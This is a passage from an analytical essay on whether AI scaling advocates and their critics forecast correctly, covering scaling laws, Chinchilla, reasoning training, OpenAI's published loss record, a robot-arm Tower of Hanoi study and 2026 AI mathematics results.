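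Marcus graded himself generously on some of his five points. He counted it in his favour that there had been only one more huge advance since the essay, though he acknowledged that he had never predicted how many there would be. He also gave himself credit because many companies now had similar models and were competing on price, a consequence he had not really spelled out until 2023. His admission about Deep Research is brief and follows a longer passage on the system's invented numbers and reasoning errors.

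He had handled an earlier surprise in much the same way. He told Ford that he had not expected IBM's Watson to win *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and that as a scientist he had trained himself to notice his mistakes. He then worked out that about 95% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia pages, so the task was narrower than it had looked. "That's almost always the answer," he said. He may well have been right about Watson, but someone who expects this explanation will rarely conclude that a method is better than he thought.

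Branwen graded the predictions in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in bracketed notes throughout the text, so readers can compare each grade with the original prediction. In the most prominent note, Branwen concedes having been wrong to think large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to release their models directly, but excuses the error by saying that the excitement over ChatGPT was impossible to predict. Further down, Branwen counts ChatGPT as fulfilling another prediction, that the next two years would probably bring at least one shift that nobody saw coming.

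Branwen was also lenient in other notes. Branwen had predicted that researchers would confirm that the largest vision models resist images designed to fool them, and graded this "not yet proven" in 2025, partly because researchers had stopped working on the question. Branwen did not grade a prediction that self-driving cars would make no major progress. In the October 2025 note in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen answered "Roughly, yes" to a question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race to build much larger systems, but did not mark as a mistake the essay's introduction, which had called such a race unlikely.

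Kokotajlo's comments under *What 2026 looks like* are shorter, and he wrote them when most of the years the story covers were still to come. After ChatGPT came out, he thought events were "basically on trend", though AI had learned to play Diplomacy well sooner than he expected and by a less general method. He had become less worried about AI propaganda but said he was "not sure why". The story had GPT-3 obsolete by the end of 2022. When a reader doubted this, he first defended the claim by saying there was hardly any reason left to use the original model. He then conceded that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

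## Whether the scaling side was right for the right reasons

Branwen, Marcus and Kokotajlo graded themselves by comparing what they had written with what happened, but that comparison doesn't show why it happened. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a writer in 2020 expected developers to use 1,000 times more compute by 2025, with no better methods. If compute rose only 30-fold but better methods made each unit of it 33 times as effective, the writer would have been about right on how capable models became, but mostly for the wrong reason.

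A scaling author was right for the right reasons if the mechanism they described caused most of the progress and did not merely look successful because errors cancelled out. Branwen expected more compute in pretraining to lower the loss, and a lower loss to bring new abilities. Kokotajlo relied on pretraining up to a point and then on reinforcement learning, so the same events can support one author's account more than the other's.

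### The scaling law after GPT-3

The claim about loss held up well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a scaling law to small models and used it to accurately predict GPT-4's final loss on code from the company's own codebase. The small models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, but wrote that other abilities remained hard to forecast.

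The law of 2020 came with a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, and that rule was badly off. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a DeepMind team, corrected it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the combination that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. For ten times the compute, the two rules recommend:

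- Kaplan and colleagues: a model 10^0.73, or about 5.4, times larger, and 10^0.27, or about 1.9, times as much text
- Hoffmann and colleagues: a model and a body of text that are each 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times larger

The difference between the two rules grows with compute. For a thousandfold increase, the older rule makes the model about 155 times larger and the training text 6.5 times larger, while the newer one makes both about 32 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan's team had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

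DeepMind tested the new rule with a model called Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against 60% for Gopher. One of the formulas that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted helps to explain why:

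L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

- Gopher: 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 ≈ 1.993
- Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from having too little text. Under this formula, even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. That margin is too small to trust, but enlarging a model without adding text clearly stops helping at some point.

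The new rule also removed most of the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found between their compute and data laws. If training text grows as the square root of compute, the data law allows loss to fall as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or 0.0475, close to the compute law's 0.050.

So scaling worked, but the emphasis on parameters was wrong. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and Chinchilla on 20. People who had extrapolated from GPT-3 to models with 100 trillion parameters were following a mistaken recipe, and developers got better models by ignoring it. Branwen adjusted quickly. In May 2022, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted that parameter counts would stop growing and that Google's PaLM would be the largest transformer of the standard kind, which uses all its parameters for every token.

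### Compute and algorithms in pretraining

Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, tried to separate the contribution of compute from that of better methods. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted scaling laws with an added term for the year, which measures how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same loss. They found that the compute needed halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Compute still contributed more than better methods, accounting for 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance.

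Their rate gives a rough split between compute and better methods for the years after GPT-3. xAI's Grok-2 came some 50 months after GPT-3 and used about 95 times as much compute, if the estimate of 3 × 10^25 operations is right. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, efficiency rises 76-fold over the same period. The two factors multiply, so their shares of the combined gain depend on their logarithms, which are nearly equal. At the ends of the confidence interval, better methods would account for about 35% or 60% of the gain. The calculation extends the rate slightly beyond the period Ho and colleagues studied and covers only pretraining, but it makes it hard to argue that growth in compute accounted for nearly all of the gain.

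Gundlach and colleagues (2025) complicated this division in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The rate found by Ho and colleagues implies that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to identify the inventions responsible. They removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much compute each had saved. Together, these accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other published work, they estimated that improvements they had not tested added less than another factor of 10, which left a more than 200-fold gain unexplained.

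"On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" traces much of the missing gain to differences in scale. Its experiments compared transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of network they replaced, at a range of sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the results account for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency, most of it from the transformer. For small models, methods had improved much more slowly than people had assumed.

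Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each token, to illustrate how an algorithm's benefit can grow with scale. The design might save 10% of the computation at 10^20 operations but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that tried it on a small model would see little reason to adopt it.

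This result supports the scaling side in one respect. The transformer dates from 2017, so it was already available when people were writing about GPT-3. If its advantage over older networks kept growing with compute after 2020, some of the progress attributed to new algorithms in a fitted trend came from running an existing one with more compute. But the result also counts against the strictest version of the scaling premise, because training LSTMs with the same compute would have produced much smaller gains.

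### Human feedback and reinforcement learning

Pretraining alone did not produce the chatbots that made language models popular. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People wrote example answers and ranked the model's attempts, and OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce answers that people would rank highly. Evaluators preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

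Scale does not easily explain such a large gain from so little compute, but the gain was mostly in usefulness. The smaller model followed instructions better without acquiring the larger one's knowledge. Raschka (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, where pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task.

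Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models more capable, not just better behaved. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the speed of progress on four measures: a general index that combines many tests, an index of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, and the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would take.

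Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a particular date. It repeatedly fitted each curve to only the earlier results and measured how well the curve predicted the next six months. Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The best description was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models.

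Epoch AI cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from this split. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and longer chains of reasoning within the same few months, so the data cannot separate their effects. The measures that accelerated also focus on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers had not been training them for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

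METR's own figures changed in the same direction. According to *METR Time Horizons*, its measure used to double about every 7 months, but for recent models it doubles about every 3.5 months. This raises the yearly increase from roughly threefold to roughly tenfold.

Progress also accelerated at different times at different companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist, a sceptic of larger language models, pointed out that the general index had risen faster in 2024 because OpenAI's models had begun improving faster. Anthropic's models accelerated about as much, but not until late 2025. nostalgebraist asked whether both changes might be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, which had reached Anthropic later. If so, the acceleration depended on when each company got the method working, and steady growth in computing power across the industry would not explain it.

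Some of the acceleration may also be a one-time gain from scaling up reinforcement learning, even if the fitted lines look like a permanently faster trend. When developers began to use reinforcement learning on checkable problems, it took up a tiny share of their training compute, so they could increase its compute much faster than that of pretraining. After it has caught up, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

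Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which could make progress look better than it is if the cost keeps rising faster than anyone can afford. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* rejects this as the main explanation for recent progress. A reader suggested checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can finish.

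### GPT-4.5 against o1 and o3

OpenAI unintentionally came close to testing these explanations. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model without reasoning training. Its reasoning models o1 and o3 were built on pretrained models that predicted text about as well as the one behind GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from 2024.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the comparison that Jared Kaplan later made from these models. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The comparison uses losses from OpenAI and scores from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's general index.

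| Model | Reasoning training | Loss of the pretrained base | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | About 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |

On Anthropic's scale, better pretraining added 10 points to GPT-4o's score for GPT-4.5, while reasoning training added 15.5 for o1 and 22 for o3. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advances about 16.6 points a year on its own scale, which seems close to Anthropic's, since Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147. If the scales are similar, GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o equals about seven months of progress and o3's about sixteen.

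The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

These figures don't show which method gives more for the money, because OpenAI has not published what either cost. o1 and o3 also use more compute on each answer. And models score higher on the index if they are good at mathematics and coding, the subjects on which developers concentrate reinforcement learning, so GPT-4.5 might have compared better on a measure of general knowledge or good prose.

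The comparison also lacks a model that combines GPT-4.5's pretraining with o3's reasoning training. If the two gains added up, such a model would score about 159. If a better base also makes reasoning training more effective, it would score higher, and the 22 points credited to reasoning training would partly depend on the quality of the base. GPT-5.5, from 2026, has a base with about the same loss as GPT-4.5, but it can't fill this gap because OpenAI had by then spent more than a year improving everything else.

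In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the split using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured each pretrained base model's loss on text published after its training, then fitted one linear formula to all 19 to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from that loss and the model's release date.

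Among models whose base models had the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their progress came from something other than lower loss, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The rest came with better pretraining, which includes better data and algorithms as well as more compute. Ivanov doubted that the figure would apply exactly to the leading companies' models, but it still suggests that pretraining and post-training both contributed substantially.

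### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of models going back to GPT-3.5. The company's chief scientist introduced them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) with a modern version of Branwen's argument, writing that the many methods in use are mostly "*harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

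The record gives mixed support for that view. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Losses then hardly improved for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-5.2 (December 2025) had about the same loss as GPT-4 (March 2023). It concludes that OpenAI's progress in between was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

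This is probably the strongest single piece of evidence against expecting pretraining to drive most AI progress through 2025. But pretraining can improve even when loss stays flat. Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted loss against training compute as well as time, because a company can use better methods to reach the same loss with less compute. OpenAI charged far less for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, so much of the company's improvement was probably in efficiency. Cheaper models then made long chains of reasoning affordable.

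In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of the published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. Under a power law, compute that grows at a steady rate lowers the loss by the same percentage every year, so the absolute reduction shrinks as the loss falls. With the exponent of 0.050 from Kaplan and colleagues and a starting loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 in a year requires 1.6 times as much compute, and a fall of 0.156 requires about 45 times as much. The exponent for OpenAI's code could well be different, and a steeper one would lower both multiples. But chips alone almost certainly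 did not produce the change.

*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user gw, offers a fairly ordinary explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research to one model around March 2026, using computing power it had acquired in the meantime. On this account, the long plateau and the steep fall are connected, and a line drawn through both would look less dramatic. gw presented this as a baseline hypothesis against which to judge others, not as an established fact.

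The measurement may also exaggerate the change. OpenAI used a small amount of its own code as the test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Recent models train on more code than older ones did, which could improve their predictions of code without improving their predictions of language in general. Ivanov found that it made little difference whether downloadable models were tested on code or on web pages, which weakens this worry but doesn't remove it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether the figures allow for that.

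Two general indexes of capability show no break in 2026 to match the one in the loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's suggested explanation, which is that models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a reasoning model solves a problem over thousands of them. METR offered this as a hypothesis and had reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual reports.

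The fall in loss came too late to affect how anyone's predictions through 2025 are scored, but it does bear on the reasons behind them. It rules out the idea that pretraining had permanently stopped improving when reasoning models took over. OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This fits Branwen's slogan that the last bits are deepest, although the model had also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky, commenting on the chart, correctly said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Branwen had admitted this in 2020, and six years later there was still no table matching abilities to losses, even though loss had kept falling.

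### Whether new ideas did the work

One could argue, mostly from the scaling side's own figures, that new ideas drove the progress. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed for almost three years, while the models went from answering homework questions to winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its pretrained base had barely improved. Companies' progress also sped up at different times, as one would expect if each had to learn a technique.

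Compute figures from Anthropic add to the case. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and the second author of the 2020 scaling laws, disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. This includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). That threshold is only about 320 times GPT-3's compute and twice what Kokotajlo had expected the largest training run to use by 2024. The largest Claude models may have exceeded it. But McCandlish also said that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

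Image generation is another example. Diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step, became the leading method soon after June 2020. Branwen wrote in 2022 that nobody had expected this, or had even tried to explain afterwards why it should have been expected.

Defenders of scaling reply that these ideas helped only large models. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) tested whether models do better when the examples in their prompt include intermediate steps. With such examples, PaLM's largest version improved from 17.9% to 56.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters gained little or nothing, so someone who had tried the idea on GPT-2 would likely have given up on it.

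DeepSeek's experience with reasoning training was similar. In its 2025 report on R1, the company applied reinforcement learning directly to its own pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, which then scored 71% on an American mathematics competition. The same approach brought a model with 32 billion parameters to only 47%, although the comparison is imperfect because the two base models differed in more than size. The smaller model reached 72.6% when it learned from R1's written solutions instead. A large model was therefore useful for discovering how to reason, but a much smaller one could then learn to reason from its solutions.

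Branwen made the same point about older research in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*. Some early papers had the right idea, such as training one model on several kinds of data, but lacked the compute or data to make it work. Conventional networks with a few adjustments overtook them. Branwen thought the bitter lesson was "bitter for both sides" because people with clever designs lost to scale, and so did people who had correctly guessed what scale would eventually make possible.

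The reply shows that scale was necessary, but the scaling side needs to show more than that. Even if an idea works only in large models, they don't benefit from it until somebody has it. Suppose reasoning training adds nothing to a tiny network and 22 points to a large one. Advocates of scale and advocates of ideas can each claim all 22 points, because the gain requires both the large network and the training. No calculation can divide the credit between them.

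A more useful test is how new the ideas were, and the main ones existed in some form by 2021. Making them work with large language models took great skill and several years, but that work was closer to the ordinary improvements many scaling authors had allowed for than to a discovery nobody had imagined.

### Credit for Branwen, Kokotajlo and Brown

Branwen was right that lower loss would come with more capable models, and GPT-4's loss followed the curve, but Branwen overestimated how much this mechanism would achieve alone. The strong scaling hypothesis does not explain why OpenAI's models kept improving in the years when their loss was flat. Branwen's full account was more accurate than the hypothesis alone, since the 2020 essay also sketched a planning agent trained on tasks such as coding. By May 2022 Branwen expected further gains from models that write out their reasoning, and thought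 that combining this with search and coding ability might bring a sudden improvement in mathematics. R1 came close to this combination, though it did not need a separate search procedure.

Some of Branwen's errors also cancelled out, as in the made-up example of compute and methods. If the largest training runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as one of the essay's calculations supposed, they would have used hundreds of thousands of times GPT-3's compute by the end of 2025. No known run came near that. The essay's alternative calculation had the compute needed for a given performance halving every 16 months, but Ho and colleagues later found that it halved every eight months from better pretraining methods alone. Branwen had called the extrapolation irresponsible, so it hardly counts as a failed forecast, but comparing it with what happened shows that more efficient methods replaced much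 of the spending the essay had imagined.

Kokotajlo has a better claim to have been right for the right reasons. In his story, pretraining produces a useful but limited model, enlarging it brings little improvement for a while, and developers make progress through reinforcement learning and by letting models run longer. OpenAI's loss record fits this sequence surprisingly well, including the pause in 2024. His main mistake about the mechanism was to choose games against people for training. Mathematics and code were better suited because a program can mark millions of answers without waiting for human players.

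His dates came out about right, which may also be partly because his errors offset each other. He expected pretraining to become ten times cheaper by 2025, but the actual drop was probably much larger. If he had been right, developers would have had less compute left for reinforcement learning and long answers, and useful agents might have arrived later. But he was too optimistic about games, since training on Diplomacy would probably have been a slower route to a coding assistant than training on code.

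Brown and colleagues gave the shortest and most accurate account of the causes. They suggested supplementing pure prediction with human judgements and reinforcement learning, which OpenAI later did. But they did not say when prediction alone would reach its limits or how much the supplements would add, so they took far less risk of being wrong than Kokotajlo did.

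## Whether the new-paradigm premise has been refuted or is still open

The new-paradigm premise contains two claims, which its holders did not always separate. The stalling claim is that deep learning would stop progressing before it produced broadly useful AI. The ceiling claim is that deep learning, however useful it becomes, cannot reach full human-level generality unless someone adds what it lacks. Supporters of scaling could be right about everything up to 2025 and still be wrong to reject the ceiling claim.

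| Author | Stalling claim | Ceiling claim |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Yes, systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" | Yes |
| Hawkins | Largely | Yes |
| Chollet | In part, for unfamiliar puzzles | Left open |
| Yudkowsky | Only for an unchanged GPT design | Suspected it, unless AGI came soon |
| Russell | Not clearly | Yes, without conceptual breakthroughs |
| Lee | No | Yes, perhaps a dozen breakthroughs away |
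| Hanson | Expected slow progress, not a halt | No |

By the end of 2025 the stalling claim had failed. People were using large pretrained networks, given further training, to write software, research questions on the web and solve Olympiad problems. Marcus can correctly answer that pretraining alone did stall for a while at OpenAI, and that the systems never became robust in his sense. But developers kept improving them, mostly with methods that the scaling side had proposed, and a tool can be broadly useful without being reliable enough to run unsupervised.

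Nobody could test the ceiling claim in that time. Only a system with full human generality, built by existing methods, would refute it, and none existed. That absence doesn't confirm the claim either, since even Kokotajlo's median date was about 2029.

How much the failure of one claim should weaken the other depends on the author's reasons. Lee expected deep learning to be useful and AGI to be distant, so the arrival of useful AI doesn't count against his view. Marcus based both claims on the lack of explicit models of the world, so the failure of one weakens the other more. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a reader in 2021 gave the ceiling claim a 50% chance of being true, and gave broadly useful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2025 if the claim was true and an 80% chance if it was false. Once such AI arrived, the chance that the claim was true would fall to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4), or about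 33%, which is a real drop but far from a refutation.

### What the critics think is missing

In a February 2025 essay for Fortune, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. He accepted that letting models reason for longer would help for a while, but noted that every company doing this was showing similar results in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of verified training data. He doubted that the approach would work as well in the open-ended real world. Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2, gave him an account of a Montana earthquake that never happened and could not label the basic parts of a bicycle.

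His conclusion was milder than his language in 2020. He wrote that scaling "may be part of the solution" but that reliable AI would probably need new ideas as well. He also told Leah Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that his own remedy, joining neural networks to classical AI, might go part of the way toward a system that can observe something and build a structured account of how it works, but would not be enough.

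Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, gave a different view in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said it was now time for research again, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

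Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared two students, one who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought current models resembled the first, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspected that developers choose training tasks with published tests in mind, which would help explain why models score so well on those tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

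Sutskever accepted that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement, and thought this might partly explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. But people also learn mathematics and coding efficiently, though their ancestors did neither, and he took this as a sign that people "might just have better machine learning, period". He said he had ideas about the missing principle but could not discuss them, so nobody outside his company can judge them.

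He also has a commercial interest in this view. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, much less than its largest rivals, and it gains if ideas matter more than computing power. He argued that good ideas can start small, noting that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed.

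Sutskever's position differs from Marcus's, though the two are easy to confuse. Sutskever expects a new learning principle for neural networks and sees no need for symbols. When Patel raised a difficulty with one training method, he replied that there was "nothing deep learning can't do". OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply soon after the interview. Better methods probably contributed to the fall, which fits his description of research with big computers.

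Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also wants to stay with neural networks. In 2022 he was among those who publicly mocked Marcus's essay about deep learning hitting a wall. Yet that year he made his own version of the ceiling claim in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He argued that a machine needs a world model, a network that predicts what a possible action would lead to in the current situation. The machine could try out several actions in the model and carry out the best one. LeCun would have the network predict an abstract summary of the future, because details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree are unpredictable and mostly don't matter. Like Marcus, LeCun thinks a system must represent how things behave, but he expects it to learn those representations.

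Sutton objects to the source of the training data. A language model learns what a person would write next, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and David Silver argued that agents should learn mostly from their own interactions with the world. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is a step in this direction, but this training normally ends before the model reaches its users.

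A released model's parameters usually stay fixed, even after a year of work. The model can use what someone tells it during a session, and a harness can save notes for the next one, but neither changes the network. Continual learning would remove this limit. Sutskever thinks it should change what people mean by AGI, because no human knows how to do every job. He would be satisfied with something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn any of them.

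### What AI researchers expected in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field, and 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to The Decoder, the report's panel of 24 researchers identified weaknesses including poor long-term planning, no continual learning, and no structured, human-like memory of past events.

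Of the 475 participants, about 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. They chose which topics to answer questions about, so the 76% may describe only some of them. For example, slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems.

Of the people who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% (roughly 160) estimated that at least half of the techniques used to reach human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic. Most people who chose this topic also said reasoning was relevant to their own research, and such people may be unusually sympathetic to symbolic methods.

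The survey is good evidence that the ceiling claim was a mainstream opinion in early 2025, but weaker evidence that it is true. Reasoning models had been public for only a few months. The question also did not specify what "scaling up" includes, so someone who expected existing methods to succeed after years of ordinary improvements could reasonably have given either answer. The language researchers surveyed in 2022 had also doubted scaling, just before very fast progress.

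### The robot arm that stacked blocks

Marcus relies on the Tufts University study of the Tower of Hanoi, *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), for evidence that hybrids generalise better. The team ran the study entirely in simulation, with a robot arm that moved blocks between three areas of a table. One of the systems tested was a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The team trained it further on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games.

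The hybrid trained on only 50 demonstrations of stacking and no complete games. From these and human labels for the steps, it learned what each action required and changed. A conventional planning program then found the sequence of moves, and small neural networks carried them out. Training took 34 minutes, while the neural model took more than a day and a half and used about 80 times as much energy.

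The hybrid's 95% success rate with three blocks, against 34% for the neural model, looks like a victory for symbolic planning. But the neural model was also clumsier. It completed a single move 87% of the time and the hybrid 99%. The three-block game takes seven moves, so if each move succeeded or failed independently, the expected rates for a whole game would be:

- Neural model: 0.87^7 ≈ 38%
- Hybrid: 0.99^7 ≈ 93%

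These are close to the measured rates, so differences in movement could explain nearly the whole gap. The failures were not really independent, since many games went wrong early and most that got past that point finished. Still, Duggan and colleagues also attributed the neural model's failures mainly to movement. Another version of the model, given a correct plan one step at a time, finished no games.

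The four-block game is better evidence for Marcus's view. The correct first move is to put the top block in the middle area, but both neural models tended to carry it to the right, as in the three-block game they had practised. Even the version with step-by-step instructions did this. It had apparently learned one sequence of movements too well to follow a different one, much as Marcus would have predicted.

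The team also asked three general-purpose models to write plans from pictures of the blocks. GPT-5 produced the best possible plan in 84% of cases and an invalid one in the rest, while two models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters never produced a valid plan. Duggan and colleagues concluded that general-purpose models are not reliable planners. A supporter of scaling would add that GPT-5, which is much larger, did far better than the other two, although the three differ in more than size.

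Other robotics research in 2026 also combined neural networks with explicit rules. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a neural network explores a scene and records its starting state, and a planner then considers only actions that the rules allow. With this design, models of 4 billion to 27 billion parameters beat larger ones that acted directly on visual input. The design is close to what Marcus proposed in 2020. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (2026), Chavan, Shi and colleagues are trying explicit maps of a task's steps for clearing workspaces and handling surgical instruments.

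These studies are good evidence for using hybrids in procedures with known rules. They are less informative about AGI because developers supply much of the structure that defines the task. Marcus himself wrote that a general system would have to work out what each situation requires.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Existing methods produced their most striking results of 2026 in mathematics. IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play* recounts that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős in May, and that an Anthropic employee used Claude Fable 5 in July to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a question about polynomials from 1939. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* reports OpenAI's September proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics and the hundreds of results the company released in October.

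The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about where a particular function equals zero. Those points govern how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and instead found a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved. That month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude.

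The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the proof language that AlphaProof used, and it passed several independent checks, according to Romero (2026) in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. To trust the result, a mathematician has to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that Lean's checker works, but need not understand the argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library as having "full confidence" in the proof.

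No one had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have retrieved a proof from its training data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that neural networks only interpolate between familiar examples, unless "interpolate" is defined broadly enough to include much of what mathematicians do. It also shows how quickly judgements about a method's limits can go out of date.

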